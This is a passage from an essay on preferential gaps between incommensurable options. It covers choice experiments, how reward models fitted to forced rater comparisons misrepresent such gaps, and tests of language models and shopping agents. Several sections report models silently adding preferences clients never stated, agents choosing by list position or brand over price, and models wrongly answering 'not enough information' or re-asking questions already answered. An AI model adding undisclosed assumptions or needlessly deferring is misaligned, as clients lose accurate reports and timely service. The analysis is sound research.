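For patients with a gap, who decides may matter more than how accurate the prediction is. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that competent people could state in advance whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide for them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the use of predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The man with cancer has no preference between chemotherapy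 and comfort care, but he may firmly prefer that his daughter make the choice, and a surrogate study could ask him about that directly.

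## Choice experiments and the preference data used to train models

Surrogate studies record an answer from every patient, whether or not he has a preference. Economists have tried to find out who lacks one by letting people postpone a choice, leave it to chance or decline to rank the options. A preferential gap is hard to observe otherwise, because someone who has to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona will book one of them, and the booking will look just like a preference. Each experiment therefore adds an alternative to choosing and needs an assumption about who would use it.

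### Postponing the choice

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, offered people a choice between a sure sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely prizes. Subjects could decide at once or wait for a second session. An indifferent person loses nothing by waiting, so the experimenters added a small bonus for deciding immediately. Much as in the small improvement test, the bonus should be enough to make anyone who is merely indifferent decide at once. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, states the design's assumption that people are indecisive exactly when they strictly prefer to postpone. On that measure, subjects' preferences were significantly incomplete, and about equally so for safer and riskier gambles.

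The bonus rules out indifference fairly well, but people can have other reasons to wait. A subject might expect to know by the second session whether she needs the money. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that people may also postpone because their preferences change, because they like to keep their options open, or because thinking takes effort.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) required some subjects to choose between real headsets and let others pay a small cost to defer the choice until the end of the experiment. According to Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, 35 per cent of subjects used that option, and those who could defer chose more consistently than those who couldn't. Incomplete but transitive preferences explained most of the deferring subjects' behaviour better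 than standard theory did. Some evidence also suggested that the subjects who had to choose became more consistent during the experiment, without learning anything new about the headsets. They may have been discovering preferences they already had, or forming preferences because they were repeatedly asked to choose.

### Leaving it to chance

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, asked people to bet 21 times on the colour of a ball, for a prize of 15 euros. Urn A held a known mix of red and black balls, which changed between bets so that the chance of winning fell from 100 per cent to zero in steps of five percentage points. Urn B held 100 balls in an unknown mix that never changed. For each bet, a subject could choose urn A, choose urn B, or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for her.

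Someone with a single estimate of her chances with urn B should tick "indifferent" at most once. If she is indifferent when urn A offers 45 per cent, she should prefer urn A at 50. About half the subjects ticked the box more than once. Although the box is labelled "indifferent", ticking it for several different chances is the pattern that the small improvement test is meant to detect.

Insensitivity to differences as small as five percentage points is unlikely to explain the pattern, at least for choices this simple. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced urn B with a certain payment, subjects hardly ever ticked the box more than once. Raising the prize for urn B did not remove the pattern.

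A more serious rival explanation is that some people like to let chance decide. Halevy and colleagues explain how randomising can be a hedge. If you bet on which of two shapes is larger and have no idea, tossing a fair coin gives you an even chance of winning whichever shape it is, and a cautious person with complete preferences might want that protection. To separate the two explanations, Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment that measured how much subjects would pay to randomise. They assumed that someone who values the hedge will pay something for it, whereas someone who only wants to avoid deciding may pay nothing. Nielsen and Rigotti summarise the result as showing that a gap in preferences explains some of the randomising and a liking for randomness explains the rest. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, compared three explanations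 of why people choose mixtures of gambles and found that the main one was stochastic choice, in which people's choices vary at random.

Halevy and colleagues dealt with the problem by working out what any reasonable set of complete preferences would allow, including those of a person who hedges. Their 218 subjects bet on which of two shapes had the larger area. For each bet, subjects also stated what known chance of winning would be just as good, and they could give a range. Subjects randomised between the shapes in 63 per cent of rounds. Indifference could explain 32 per cent of those rounds, and hedging another 38 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent fitted neither explanation. Halevy and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on how often gaps in preferences occur, because someone with a gap can also behave as if she had none.

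In this experiment, subjects bet correctly about equally often on a pair of squares (58 per cent) and a pair of rectangles with almost exactly the same areas (55 per cent). But half of them treated the squares as an exact toss-up, while only 18 per cent did so for the rectangles. Their answers also conflicted with complete preferences more often for the rectangles (28 per cent of rounds) than for the squares (19 per cent). Rectangles differ in two dimensions and squares in only one, so having to weigh two dimensions against each other seems to make options incommensurable even when the task is no harder.

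However, these gaps concern beliefs. Everyone in the experiment wanted the prize, and one shape was larger, so measuring the shapes would have settled every choice. An agent acting for such a person should do that. But once the traveller knows the facts about Lisbon and Barcelona, no measurement would help an agent choose between them.

### Declining to rank

Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment comes closest to the traveller's situation, because its subjects trained a program that later chose for them. The 639 people in the main sample compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid 2 dollars for a verb and 14 dollars for any other word. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". The program used their answers to predict which of two other gambles they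 would prefer, and subjects selected for a bonus received the predicted gamble. The program ignored comparisons answered with "I don't know", so subjects had a reason to give this answer when a guess would make the prediction less accurate.

In the main sample, 39 per cent of subjects gave that answer at least once, but it was given in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Even the subjects who gave it did so in only about 7 per cent of their comparisons. The most undecided subject gave it in 17 of 50.

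Subjects in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment seem to have meant different things by "I don't know" and "exactly the same". When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent answered "the same" and fewer than 1 per cent "I don't know". Subjects also tended to say "the same" about gambles with similar payoffs and "I don't know" about gambles whose payoffs were further apart. This fits the view that gaps in preference arise when people have to trade a large gain on one side against a large loss on the other.

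A further check is less informative because its predictions also hold for indifference. If you can't rank gamble P against gamble R, or are indifferent between them, you shouldn't prefer R to something better than P, or prefer something worse than P to R. When people couldn't rank the gambles, their answers agreed with these two predictions 87 and 78 per cent of the time. When they were indifferent, the figures were 89 and 79 per cent. Adding a dollar to P would have been a better test, because people who were indifferent should then prefer P, while people who couldn't rank the gambles might still be unable to.

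Separating gaps from uncertainty is harder. In another treatment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs from 200 new subjects. When offered two gambles that both paid 14 dollars in one case and paid different, unknown amounts in the other, 36 per cent answered "I don't know". These people lacked information, and their answer doesn't show whether they would still have been undecided with it. But when the experimenters told further groups the exact chance of winning, 37 per cent still used the answer at least once, so uncertainty about the odds can't explain most of the original result. More likely, people had not settled how much risk they were willing to take, which is the attitude Thoma's doctor has to guess.

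Halevy and colleagues criticise the design because subjects could not be sure that honest answers would serve them best and could not teach the program that they wanted to randomise. Nielsen and Rigotti concede that their method is not strictly proof against manipulation. But they found the same pattern with two quite different prediction programs, and when one gamble paid more than the other in every case, 89 per cent of answers favoured it.

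Their subjects also answered all the questions a second time with only two options, "rank 1 higher" or "rank 2 higher". When subjects had stated a firm preference in the four-option version, they chose the opposite gamble 14 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they don't know about. On that reading, 98 per cent of subjects have incomplete preferences.

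This figure is weak evidence of incomplete preferences, because occasional mistakes could produce one as high. Each subject stated a firm preference in about 45 comparisons. If people with complete preferences misclicked or lost concentration in one comparison out of fifteen, about 95 per cent of them would reverse at least once. Better evidence is that the questions with the most reversals also drew the most "I don't know" answers, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80. Some comparisons seem to be harder for everyone, although people with complete preferences would also reverse on close calls.

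The share of people who appear to have gaps depends heavily on the experiment's design. In earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review, about 10 per cent of subjects displayed indecision when the experimenter would choose for them, and 87 per cent did when they could mark themselves "not sure" but still had to name a switching point. Together, the experiments make it very likely that some people have gaps they can report. They don't support a single estimate of how common gaps are, least of all for choices between cities or careers.

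### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers of language models also collect comparisons, but they usually require people to choose even when they can't rank the options. In the common procedure, as Benavoli and colleagues describe it, a language model writes two answers to the same request and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. Engineers use many such picks to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

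Engineers commonly fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two options, the chance that a rater picks A over B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

The chance that a person picks one option over another is modelled as the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

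Suppose a rater with the traveller's tastes compares recommendations for full-price Lisbon, Barcelona and discounted Lisbon, and sees each pair 100 times. She prefers discounted Lisbon to full-price Lisbon, and picks it 95 times and the full-price trip five times by mistake. She has no preference between Barcelona and either Lisbon trip, so those picks split evenly. The best-fitting scores are −0.66 for full-price Lisbon, 0 for Barcelona and 0.66 for discounted Lisbon.

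| Comparison | Picks for the first trip | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Lisbon or full-price Lisbon | 95 of 100 | 79% |
| Discounted Lisbon or Barcelona | 50 of 100 | 66% |
| Barcelona or full-price Lisbon | 50 of 100 | 66% |

The model assigns her two preferences she doesn't have and understates the one she does. This is unavoidable because discounted Lisbon's lead over full-price Lisbon must equal its lead over Barcelona plus Barcelona's lead over full-price Lisbon. The even splits require the last two leads to be zero, but the 95 picks require them to add up to 2.94. The fitted scores are a compromise, and no other set fits these picks better.

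Collecting more of the clearest data doesn't help. If the rater compared the two Lisbon trips 1,000 times and picked the discounted one 950 times, the model would better match her real preference, predicting that she picks the discounted trip 92 per cent of the time. But it would also predict that she picks discounted Lisbon over Barcelona 78 per cent of the time. As the evidence that she prefers a discount grows, the model also gives the discount more weight in her choice between the cities.

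The problem gets worse when an agent acts on the scores. The model at least predicts that she would pick Barcelona over discounted Lisbon about a third of the time, but an agent that books whichever trip scores highest will never book Barcelona while the discount lasts.

An engineer could tell from the picks that one score per trip does not describe this rater. If the fitted model were right, a 50–50 split where it predicts 66 per cent would be rare in 100 comparisons. But to see the mismatch, she would need data in which the same pairs recur and some options are slight improvements on others.

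She would also have to know who made the picks. A hundred different raters could produce the same table if half firmly preferred Lisbon, half firmly preferred Barcelona and twenty euros changed nobody's mind. A reward model fitted to the pooled picks treats their disagreement the same way as the traveller's gap, but an agent should respond to them differently. It should find out which city each rater prefers, but it should not keep looking for a preference that the traveller doesn't have.

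### What a recorded choice shows

Wang calls the difficulty with such records the "unreliability problem". Suppose the traveller's records show that she once chose Lisbon over Barcelona. The booking would look the same whether she had preferred Lisbon all along, picked it without preferring it, or started with no preference and formed one by deliberating. The last possibility is close to a commitment in Chang's sense, though Wang does not claim that an act of will created a new reason.

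The difference matters when the agent has to choose again. If she preferred Lisbon all along, the agent has some reason to book it when the same two trips come up again. If she picked Lisbon without preferring it, last year's booking gives the agent no guidance. If she formed a preference while choosing, the agent should follow it from then on, but should not assume she already had it when she made earlier bookings. A system that stores only "Lisbon over Barcelona" cannot distinguish these cases.

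Watching a person make more choices is only limited help in telling whether they have a preference. People can choose regularly without one, like Thoma's shopper who always takes the lettuce on the left, and people with firm preferences can choose inconsistently. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects reversed 14 per cent of the preferences they had described as rankings, and Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people in many experiments choose differently when they face the same risky decision again. Asking repeatedly may also change the answer, if the headset buyers who grew more consistent were forming preferences as they chose.

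Wang thinks it is possible in principle to train an AI system to reproduce how people respond to hard choices, given enough good human-labeled data. But Wang doubts that giving raters a button for "incommensurable" beside the one for "equal" would produce such data, because raters would have to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and from not knowing enough, and most people are unfamiliar with the concept. A small group of trained experts could perhaps use the button properly, but they would not represent everybody else.

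The experiments support half of this worry. Ordinary people distinguished "I don't know" from "the same" with very little instruction, so telling a gap from indifference may be easier than Wang expects. But they also answered "I don't know" when information was missing, so Wang is right that a single button would mix gaps with uncertainty.

Raters may not need to understand incommensurability. A program could apply the small improvement test by asking up to three ordinary questions. It could ask which trip the rater prefers and, if she has no preference, ask again with twenty euros off one of them. If she still has no preference, it could ask whether there is anything she would want to find out before deciding. This takes longer than one click, so a developer might do it only for a sample of the comparisons where raters hesitate or disagree. Any rater could take part, so the developer wouldn't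 need a group of experts.

Gaps appeared in only 3 per cent of comparisons in Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment, and they conclude that forced choices capture people's tastes fairly well in tasks that simple. If gaps were that rare everywhere, Wang's problem would matter little. But two answers from a chatbot can differ in accuracy, length, tone and caution at once, and the results for distant gambles and for rectangles both suggest that people have more gaps when options differ in more ways. In the treatment with hidden payoffs and deliberately complicated formulas, 76 per cent of subjects used "I don't know" at least once. Missing information caused part of that increase, so it can't be read as a measure of gaps, though raters who judge an answer on an unfamiliar subject often lack information too.

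### Letting raters decline

A "no preference" button improves a reward model only if the engineers use the answers well. The easiest method is to count each such answer as half a pick for each side. In the example, this gives the same data as the even splits, and therefore the same scores. Even if the rater said she had no preference, the model would still predict that she leans towards discounted Lisbon.

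Another method is to leave those comparisons out, as Nielsen and Rigotti's program did. The model then learns only from the two Lisbon trips and correctly predicts that she picks the discounted one 95 per cent of the time. Her remaining answers don't rank Barcelona against either trip. But the reward model must still give Barcelona a score, which will depend on whatever it learned elsewhere, such as from other raters' picks. Leaving the comparisons out therefore keeps a false preference out of the data, but the model's scores can still imply one.

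Letting people decline to choose made their choices modestly more consistent. When subjects had to choose one of two gambles, 4 per cent of the choices that Nielsen and Rigotti checked were intransitive, meaning that a subject ranked P above Q, Q above R and R above P. When subjects could decline or call gambles equal, the figure was 1.7 per cent for firm preferences and 3.3 per cent when answers of "exactly the same" were also counted. Of the violations under forced choice, 29 per cent involved a comparison that the subject had elsewhere marked as equal or unknown, but so did 22 per cent of the consistent choices.

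A more careful method treats "no preference" as a third outcome with its own probability. In the Bradley-Terry formula, each option has a weight of e to the power of its score, and the chance of picking an option is its share of the total weight. A standard extension adds a weight for "no preference", equal to a constant times the geometric mean of the two options' weights, so the probability of this answer is highest when the scores are equal. The constant is fitted along with the scores.

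Suppose the rater now presses the button in all 200 comparisons that involve Barcelona and otherwise answers as before. The best fit predicts "no preference" in 90 per cent of those comparisons, a great improvement on 66–34. But it still predicts that she will press the button 20 per cent of the time when comparing the two Lisbon trips, although she never did. The scores still rank discounted Lisbon above Barcelona and Barcelona above full-price Lisbon. An agent that used the predicted answers could tell when to ask her, but one that only compared scores would book Lisbon with the same confidence as before.

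A partial ranking would preserve more of what she thinks. If she saw all three trips at once, she could rank discounted Lisbon above full-price Lisbon and leave Barcelona unranked against either. Engineers could then fit several reward models together, requiring them to agree on the pairs she ranked and disagree on the pairs she declined to rank. Such rankings would supply the training data for the jury of models that Wang proposes. The simulation by Benavoli and colleagues suggests that a program can learn from such choices, at least when the task is simple.

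Such training would go wrong if it used the same label for preference gaps and missing information. A rater who skips a comparison because she has never been to Barcelona might rank the cities immediately after seeing a few photographs. If the models learned to disagree about Barcelona because she skipped the comparison, the agent would treat the choice as hard when it should have sent her the photographs.

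## Tests of AI models and records of systems in use

Engineers use scores fitted to raters' choices to train language models, and researchers have tested how the trained models choose when two respectable values conflict. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) put 1,730 dilemmas to 20 models in an early test, *Right vs. Right*. In one dilemma, a woman discovers that her brother has been cheating on his wife, and she can either urge him to confess or keep his secret. Each model answered every dilemma in four versions, two of which reversed the order of the actions.

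When the better models gave the same answer to all four versions of a dilemma, they chose truth over loyalty 93 per cent of the time, long-term over short-term benefits 84 per cent, the community over the individual 72 per cent, and mercy over justice 68 per cent. These figures leave out the dilemmas on which a model's answer varied, which are the first place to look for hard choices. Answers varied on about a sixth of the dilemmas for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nearly a third for GPT-3.5. Much of this variation was probably confusion, though. Reversing the actions alone changed Claude's answer only 4 per cent of the time, and most of the other changes appeared when the form of the question changed.

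Yuan and colleagues then attached a bad outcome to the action a model had chosen and a good outcome to the alternative. GPT-4o switched its choice in only 5.6 per cent of dilemmas, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B switched in 31.9 per cent. A person with a preferential gap ignores small improvements but should respond to large ones, so GPT-4o's answers look more like a firm ranking, or a fixed habit of answering, than a gap. Telling the models that one value mattered more than the other steered them better than showing them up to ten examples of such choices.

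Newer models still give one-sided answers to questions that divide people. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares the answers of at least 1,200 people with those of 23 leading models on ten value conflicts. The majority among the people ranged from 52 to 74 per cent. Where most of the models' answers matched the people's majority, the models' majority was 87 to 99 per cent. On three of the ten conflicts, most of the models' answers went against the people's majority. A split among people doesn't show that any of them has a gap in their preferences, since each may hold a firm view. But when an adviser gives the same answer 99 times in 100, users can't tell from its answers even that people disagree.

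### Discretion in the training data

The way raters handled cases that the rules didn't settle may be part of the explanation. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied two public collections of paired answers, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. A rater then had to use discretion, deciding which principle should prevail.

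Buyl and colleagues used these conflicts to work out how each rater or model ranked the principles, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. They scored the difference between rankings from 0 per cent for the same order to 100 per cent for the reverse, with unrelated rankings averaging 50. On HH-RLHF, two reward models that they trained on the human choices differed from the human ranking by 14 and 21 per cent. Language models trained with those reward models did not take on the human ranking. Llama-3 8B differed from it by 69 per cent before this training and 71 per cent after. Among commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from it by 35 and 37 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3 by 53.

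The human ranking is itself an unreliable standard. Even when no principles conflicted, the human raters went against them in 29 per cent of cases on HH-RLHF and 14 per cent on the other collection. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that the raters may have misread or ignored the principles. GPT-4o could also have been wrong about what the principles required, since it was the only judge of that.

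A conflict between principles also does not by itself make a choice hard. As Wang points out, it shows only that each answer is better in some respect, which is true of many easy choices too. The method also counts raters as indifferent whenever they prefer neither answer, so it does not distinguish ties from gaps, and it leaves those pairs out of the scores. A model that declined to choose only in the hard cases would therefore get no credit for doing so.

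### Can behaviour reveal a hard choice?

Wang argues that no test of this kind could show that a model recognises incommensurable options. A model's choices look the same whether the options are incommensurable, equal or merely uncertain, and economic tests of language models usually assume that the model either has a preference or is indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports nearly perfect completeness for most of the models it tested, yet some of them did not treat two identical portfolios alike, and most of the open-weight models tended to choose whichever option came first. Choosing the first of two identical portfolios counts as an answer, but it does not show that the model prefers that portfolio.

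The objection holds for single choices, but less well for patterns of choices. The small improvement test also relies on what people say and choose, and it can rule out that two options are equally good, though not that the person doesn't know which is better. The experimenter's choice of questions therefore affects what a test can establish.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) ran the closest existing test of whether a model can notice a gap, reported in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model OSS-120B a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Suppose a tourist ranks a cathedral above a castle, the castle above a museum and the museum above a park. One tour offers the cathedral and the park, the other the castle and the museum. Her ranking doesn't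 settle which tour she would prefer, because she ranks the cathedral above the castle but the park below the museum.

In almost every such case, all four models chose the bundle with the single best item, here the tour with the cathedral, even when that bundle held one item and the other held twenty. Few of their answers mentioned that this rule was an assumption. An agent that reasons this way about a client's instructions will add a preference she never stated, usually without disclosing it in its report.

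Prompting had mixed effects when Hosseini and colleagues asked models about incomplete rankings. When "not enough information" was offered as a possible answer, Gemini became better at spotting the undetermined cases, but Claude started to choose that answer even when the ranking settled the matter. With free answers, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often declared two items incomparable because they had missed a chain of comparisons that linked them. An agent with that fault would keep going back to its principal with questions she had already answered.

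The correct answer in this test is that the stated preferences don't settle the question. This answer applies both to a tourist whose preferences have a gap and to one who knows exactly which tour she wants but hasn't said so. Recognizing this is still a useful first step for a booking agent, since in both cases it should not claim to know which tour she wants.

The researchers in these experiments did not improve one option slightly and ask again. Anyone running such a test would first have to check that the model notices the improvement. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) offered models several identical products, one of which was 1 per cent cheaper. GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper one in more than a quarter of trials, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than 63 per cent. If such a model stayed with Barcelona after Lisbon became slightly cheaper, it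 might have overlooked the discount. Errors were less frequent with larger discounts and in newer models.

In the forum post *An incommensurability benchmark?*, McCay suggests a sort of Turing test to find out whether models are getting better at responding rationally to incommensurable values, and invites other ideas. The post can serve as a reply to Wang, though it was not written as one, because it treats the matter as something that researchers could measure over time. But a machine succeeds in a Turing test if its answers pass for a person's, so a model could do well by writing convincingly about feeling torn and still book Lisbon because it was first on the list.

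Models' stated values are a poor guide to their choices. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a general questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models gave less priority to abstract concerns and more to established practice, personal agency and the welfare of people close at hand. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work that found large differences between models' stated preferences and those their choices revealed.

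A better benchmark would therefore score what an agent does with a client's file. Some files would settle the choice, some would lack a fact that the client could supply, and some would record her answers to the small improvement test and so reveal a gap. The agent would lose points if it asked her when the file settled the choice, or if it booked in the other cases without either asking her or telling her that it had picked. Such a benchmark would show whether a client could rely on the agent, but not whether the agent grasps why the choice is hard, which is Wang's deeper concern.

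### What shopping agents do with close alternatives

Experiments with shopping agents are closer to the traveller's situation. Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop in which an agent saw eight real listings for a product, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four. They told the agent that the customer had no particular requirements, and asked it to choose what would suit a typical person and explain what made that product superior. These instructions have the agent choose for a generic "reasonable person" and leave it little room to answer that two toothpastes would do equally well.

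The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to estimate how much each affected the choice. If all eight products were identical and position made no difference, each position would get 12.5 per cent of purchases, but the published estimates imply a very different distribution.

| Model | Most favoured place | Share | Least favoured place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
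| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

Choosing by position would not harm the customer if the products were identical, but position also outweighed differences that customers care about. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped, and the effect persisted when they received a plain ranked list instead of a web page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a customer could start getting different products without changing her instructions.

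The order in which offers arrive can also affect which one an agent chooses. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where agents look for restaurants and building contractors, exchange messages with them and pay. When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position on the list about equally often. But models accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and hardly ever the third. Accepting the first good offer is sensible when the options are equally eligible, but an agent that accepts before the other offers arrive can't know whether they are. Accepting the first offer also gives restaurants a reason to spend money on answering fast instead of on better food.

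In some settings, the order of options acts only as a tie-breaker. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between two software tools. When the descriptions were identical, two of the models picked the first-listed tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. For one of these models, the effect vanished when a limit on what a tool covered decided the choice. But when the description praised a tool whose numerical limit was too small for the request, the same model strongly favoured whichever tool came second, although only one of the two could do the job. Other models leaned in different directions.

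Brands can also break ties. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a model recommended a fictional brand about 97 per cent of the time when its product was clearly better than a real brand's, and favoured the real brand only when the products looked alike. *PriceBench* (2026) tested agents that book hotels. Of 23 models, 11 favoured all five big chains over an independent hotel with the same price and measured quality, and 7 still did so after the researchers controlled for neighbourhood. *PriceBench* leaves open whether this is a preference or an association absorbed in training, because behaviour alone can't show which it is, and notes that the chain gets the booking either way.

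Suppose the Lisbon trip includes a chain hotel and the Barcelona trip an independent one. The agent might choose Lisbon because of the hotel brand, which has never mattered to the traveller. Sellers can also exploit such tie-breakers, although the traveller authorised only her agent to choose between eligible trips. In the mock shop, an "Overall Pick" label from the platform raised a product's chance of selection from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model. When Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite a product's description to appeal to the agents, the product's sales rose significantly in a quarter of the cases, once by 23.6 percentage points.

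Engineers can reduce the effect of order with little extra work by having the agent compare the two trips twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the choice changes with the order, the agent has found no stable ranking and should not report one. If it still has to pick, a random number generator outside the model can decide. Reversing the order does not reduce the influence of brands, so the engineers would also have to hide the hotels' names while the agent compares the trips.

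### When millions of picks lean the same way

A model's tendency to favour one option may matter when many people use the same few models, even if it does no harm to any one customer. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each included the brand it favoured most among its top recommendations in 70 to 76 per cent of answers. According to the review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), early evidence suggests that demand from AI agents is more uniform than demand from people.

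Different developers' models also tend to agree with one another. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) asked a range of models about 42 kinds of product. When the models were asked to name a brand, the most common answer accounted for 76 per cent of replies. When they had to pick one, they often switched from the famous brand to the same alternative, for instance from Doritos to KIND for snacks. In a spot check, the recent Claude Opus 5.5 followed the same pattern in most categories and never used the available web search. The models disagreed most about AI assistants. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92 per cent of their answers, while other developers' models did so in 15 per cent.

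Economists call such uniformity algorithmic monoculture. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) recounts a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that people can end up worse off when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than what each of them used before, because they then all make the same errors. A choice between incommensurable options may involve no error, but it can still cause crowding if everyone's algorithm makes the same choice.

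Suppose a million clients share the traveller's preferences and use a travel site that lists Lisbon first. If each agent tossed a fair coin, about 500,000 people would go to each city. If the agents instead chose the first trip on the list three times out of four, 750,000 would go to Lisbon. If the extra demand raised the price there by thirty euros, the agents would still have no reason to change their picks, because the clients would prefer Barcelona only if Lisbon cost at least forty euros more. Had the clients been indifferent, a single extra euro would have led their agents to choose Barcelona, and the price in Lisbon would have come down again. Preferential gaps make the agents' bias toward Lisbon last longer because they remove that correction.

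Many people lose even though no individual pick was wrong. If coin tosses had decided the trips, 500,000 clients would have visited Lisbon at the old price. Together they now pay 15 million euros more for the same trips. The other 250,000 get a more expensive Lisbon trip instead of a Barcelona trip, and prefer neither. The clients who still go to Barcelona may gain a little if prices there fall. Nobody could detect the loss by checking bookings one at a time, so a regulator or the company has good reason to look at them together.

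How long such a lean lasts also depends on the market. A full hotel, for example, can't take another booking, however highly it is ranked. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which language models choose the carriers. The models agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether they kept agreeing depended on how the market let prices, capacities and ratings respond.

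Telling the agents to spread out may not be enough to make their choices differ. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models coordinated well, but when the rewards favoured different choices, they stayed about as similar to one another, whereas people diverged. Making a separate random draw for each client avoids this problem because the draws don't depend on what the models have in common.

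### Trade-offs that people settle in advance

Designers of systems that allocate organs or drive cars can settle the trade-off before any particular choice comes up. The liver simulations that Wang describes covered seven distribution schemes. For each policy, Bertsimas and colleagues recorded total deaths, how much access varied between regions, how far the organs travelled, and how transplants were distributed among patients with more and less severe illness. They kept these results separate instead of adding them up, so that policymakers could see what each policy would sacrifice.

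A small change in policy can decide who gets a liver. Suppose one patient has an urgency score of 32 and is 500 kilometres away, and another has a score of 29 and is 100 kilometres away. If the policy subtracts half a point per 100 kilometres, the first patient leads by 29.5 to 28.5. If it subtracts a full point, the second leads by 28 to 27. The algorithm ranks the patients clearly under either penalty, but choosing the penalty is hard. The study shows that researchers can lay out the outcomes of different policies without choosing one themselves. Because it is a simulation, it doesn't show how officials would choose or whether patients would accept the result. Policymakers could also compare only the outcomes that the researchers had decided to record.

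In driving software, the same kind of decision is much harder to see because it lies in the weights that the car's planner uses to score possible paths. Engineers study how sensitive the planner is to these weights and look for ranges that work reliably in different driving conditions. A range of weights can be reliable without being fair, so these ranges differ from Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible weightings, though they may look similar. Wang cites the view that the real ethics of automated driving lies in how cars distribute risk during ordinary journeys, for example when they leave a cyclist less room to save the passenger a few seconds. The cyclist is not the car's principal and never agreed to the weights. Developers could at least publish a map of the alternatives, as the liver researchers did.

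Companies that train assistants have sometimes left the balance between values even less explicit than it is in a car or a liver policy, where a critic can at least ask who chose the number. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's earlier explanation of its "constitution", the list of principles it used to train Claude. At each step the model drew one principle and judged an answer by it, and over the whole training it used every principle many times. The balance between conflicting principles therefore emerged from many separate judgements. Anthropic also wrote that it had largely let its human raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful.

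### Confirming a purchase and choosing between two

According to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), Amazon's Buy for Me asks customers to confirm the details of an order before it completes the purchase. This protects them from the wrong size or an unexpected price, but it doesn't let them make hard choices themselves. If the traveller sees only the Lisbon trip and a confirm button, she will probably press it, because Lisbon is a good trip. She won't learn that Barcelona was just as eligible, and the company may record her click as a preference for Lisbon.

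*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* compares two ways of using AI in a shop. An assistant recommends two products and the customer chooses between them, whereas an agent selects one product and the customer decides only whether to buy it. For someone with a gap, the assistant is much closer to what Chang recommends. In this economic model, the platform decides which of the two its customers get, so whether the traveller faces her own hard choice could depend on which earns the platform more. The model cannot represent her gap, since it assumes that the AI knows each customer's true utility and breaks ties in favour of higher quality.

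People seem to want less direction from AI than from human experts. Wiesenfeld and Nov asked members of the public about four designs for an adviser in a health scenario and a finance scenario. Participants consistently rejected the designs that restricted their autonomy. They favoured information and a recommendation from a human expert, but information alone from an AI. These are opinions about imagined advisers, and people may behave differently when they are tired and have a trip to book. The traveller also wants the agent to make a booking, not just advise her. But when neither trip is better for her, a recommendation would suggest a ranking that doesn't exist. Showing her both trips and how they differ would give her what these participants wanted from an AI, and she could still ask the agent to choose.
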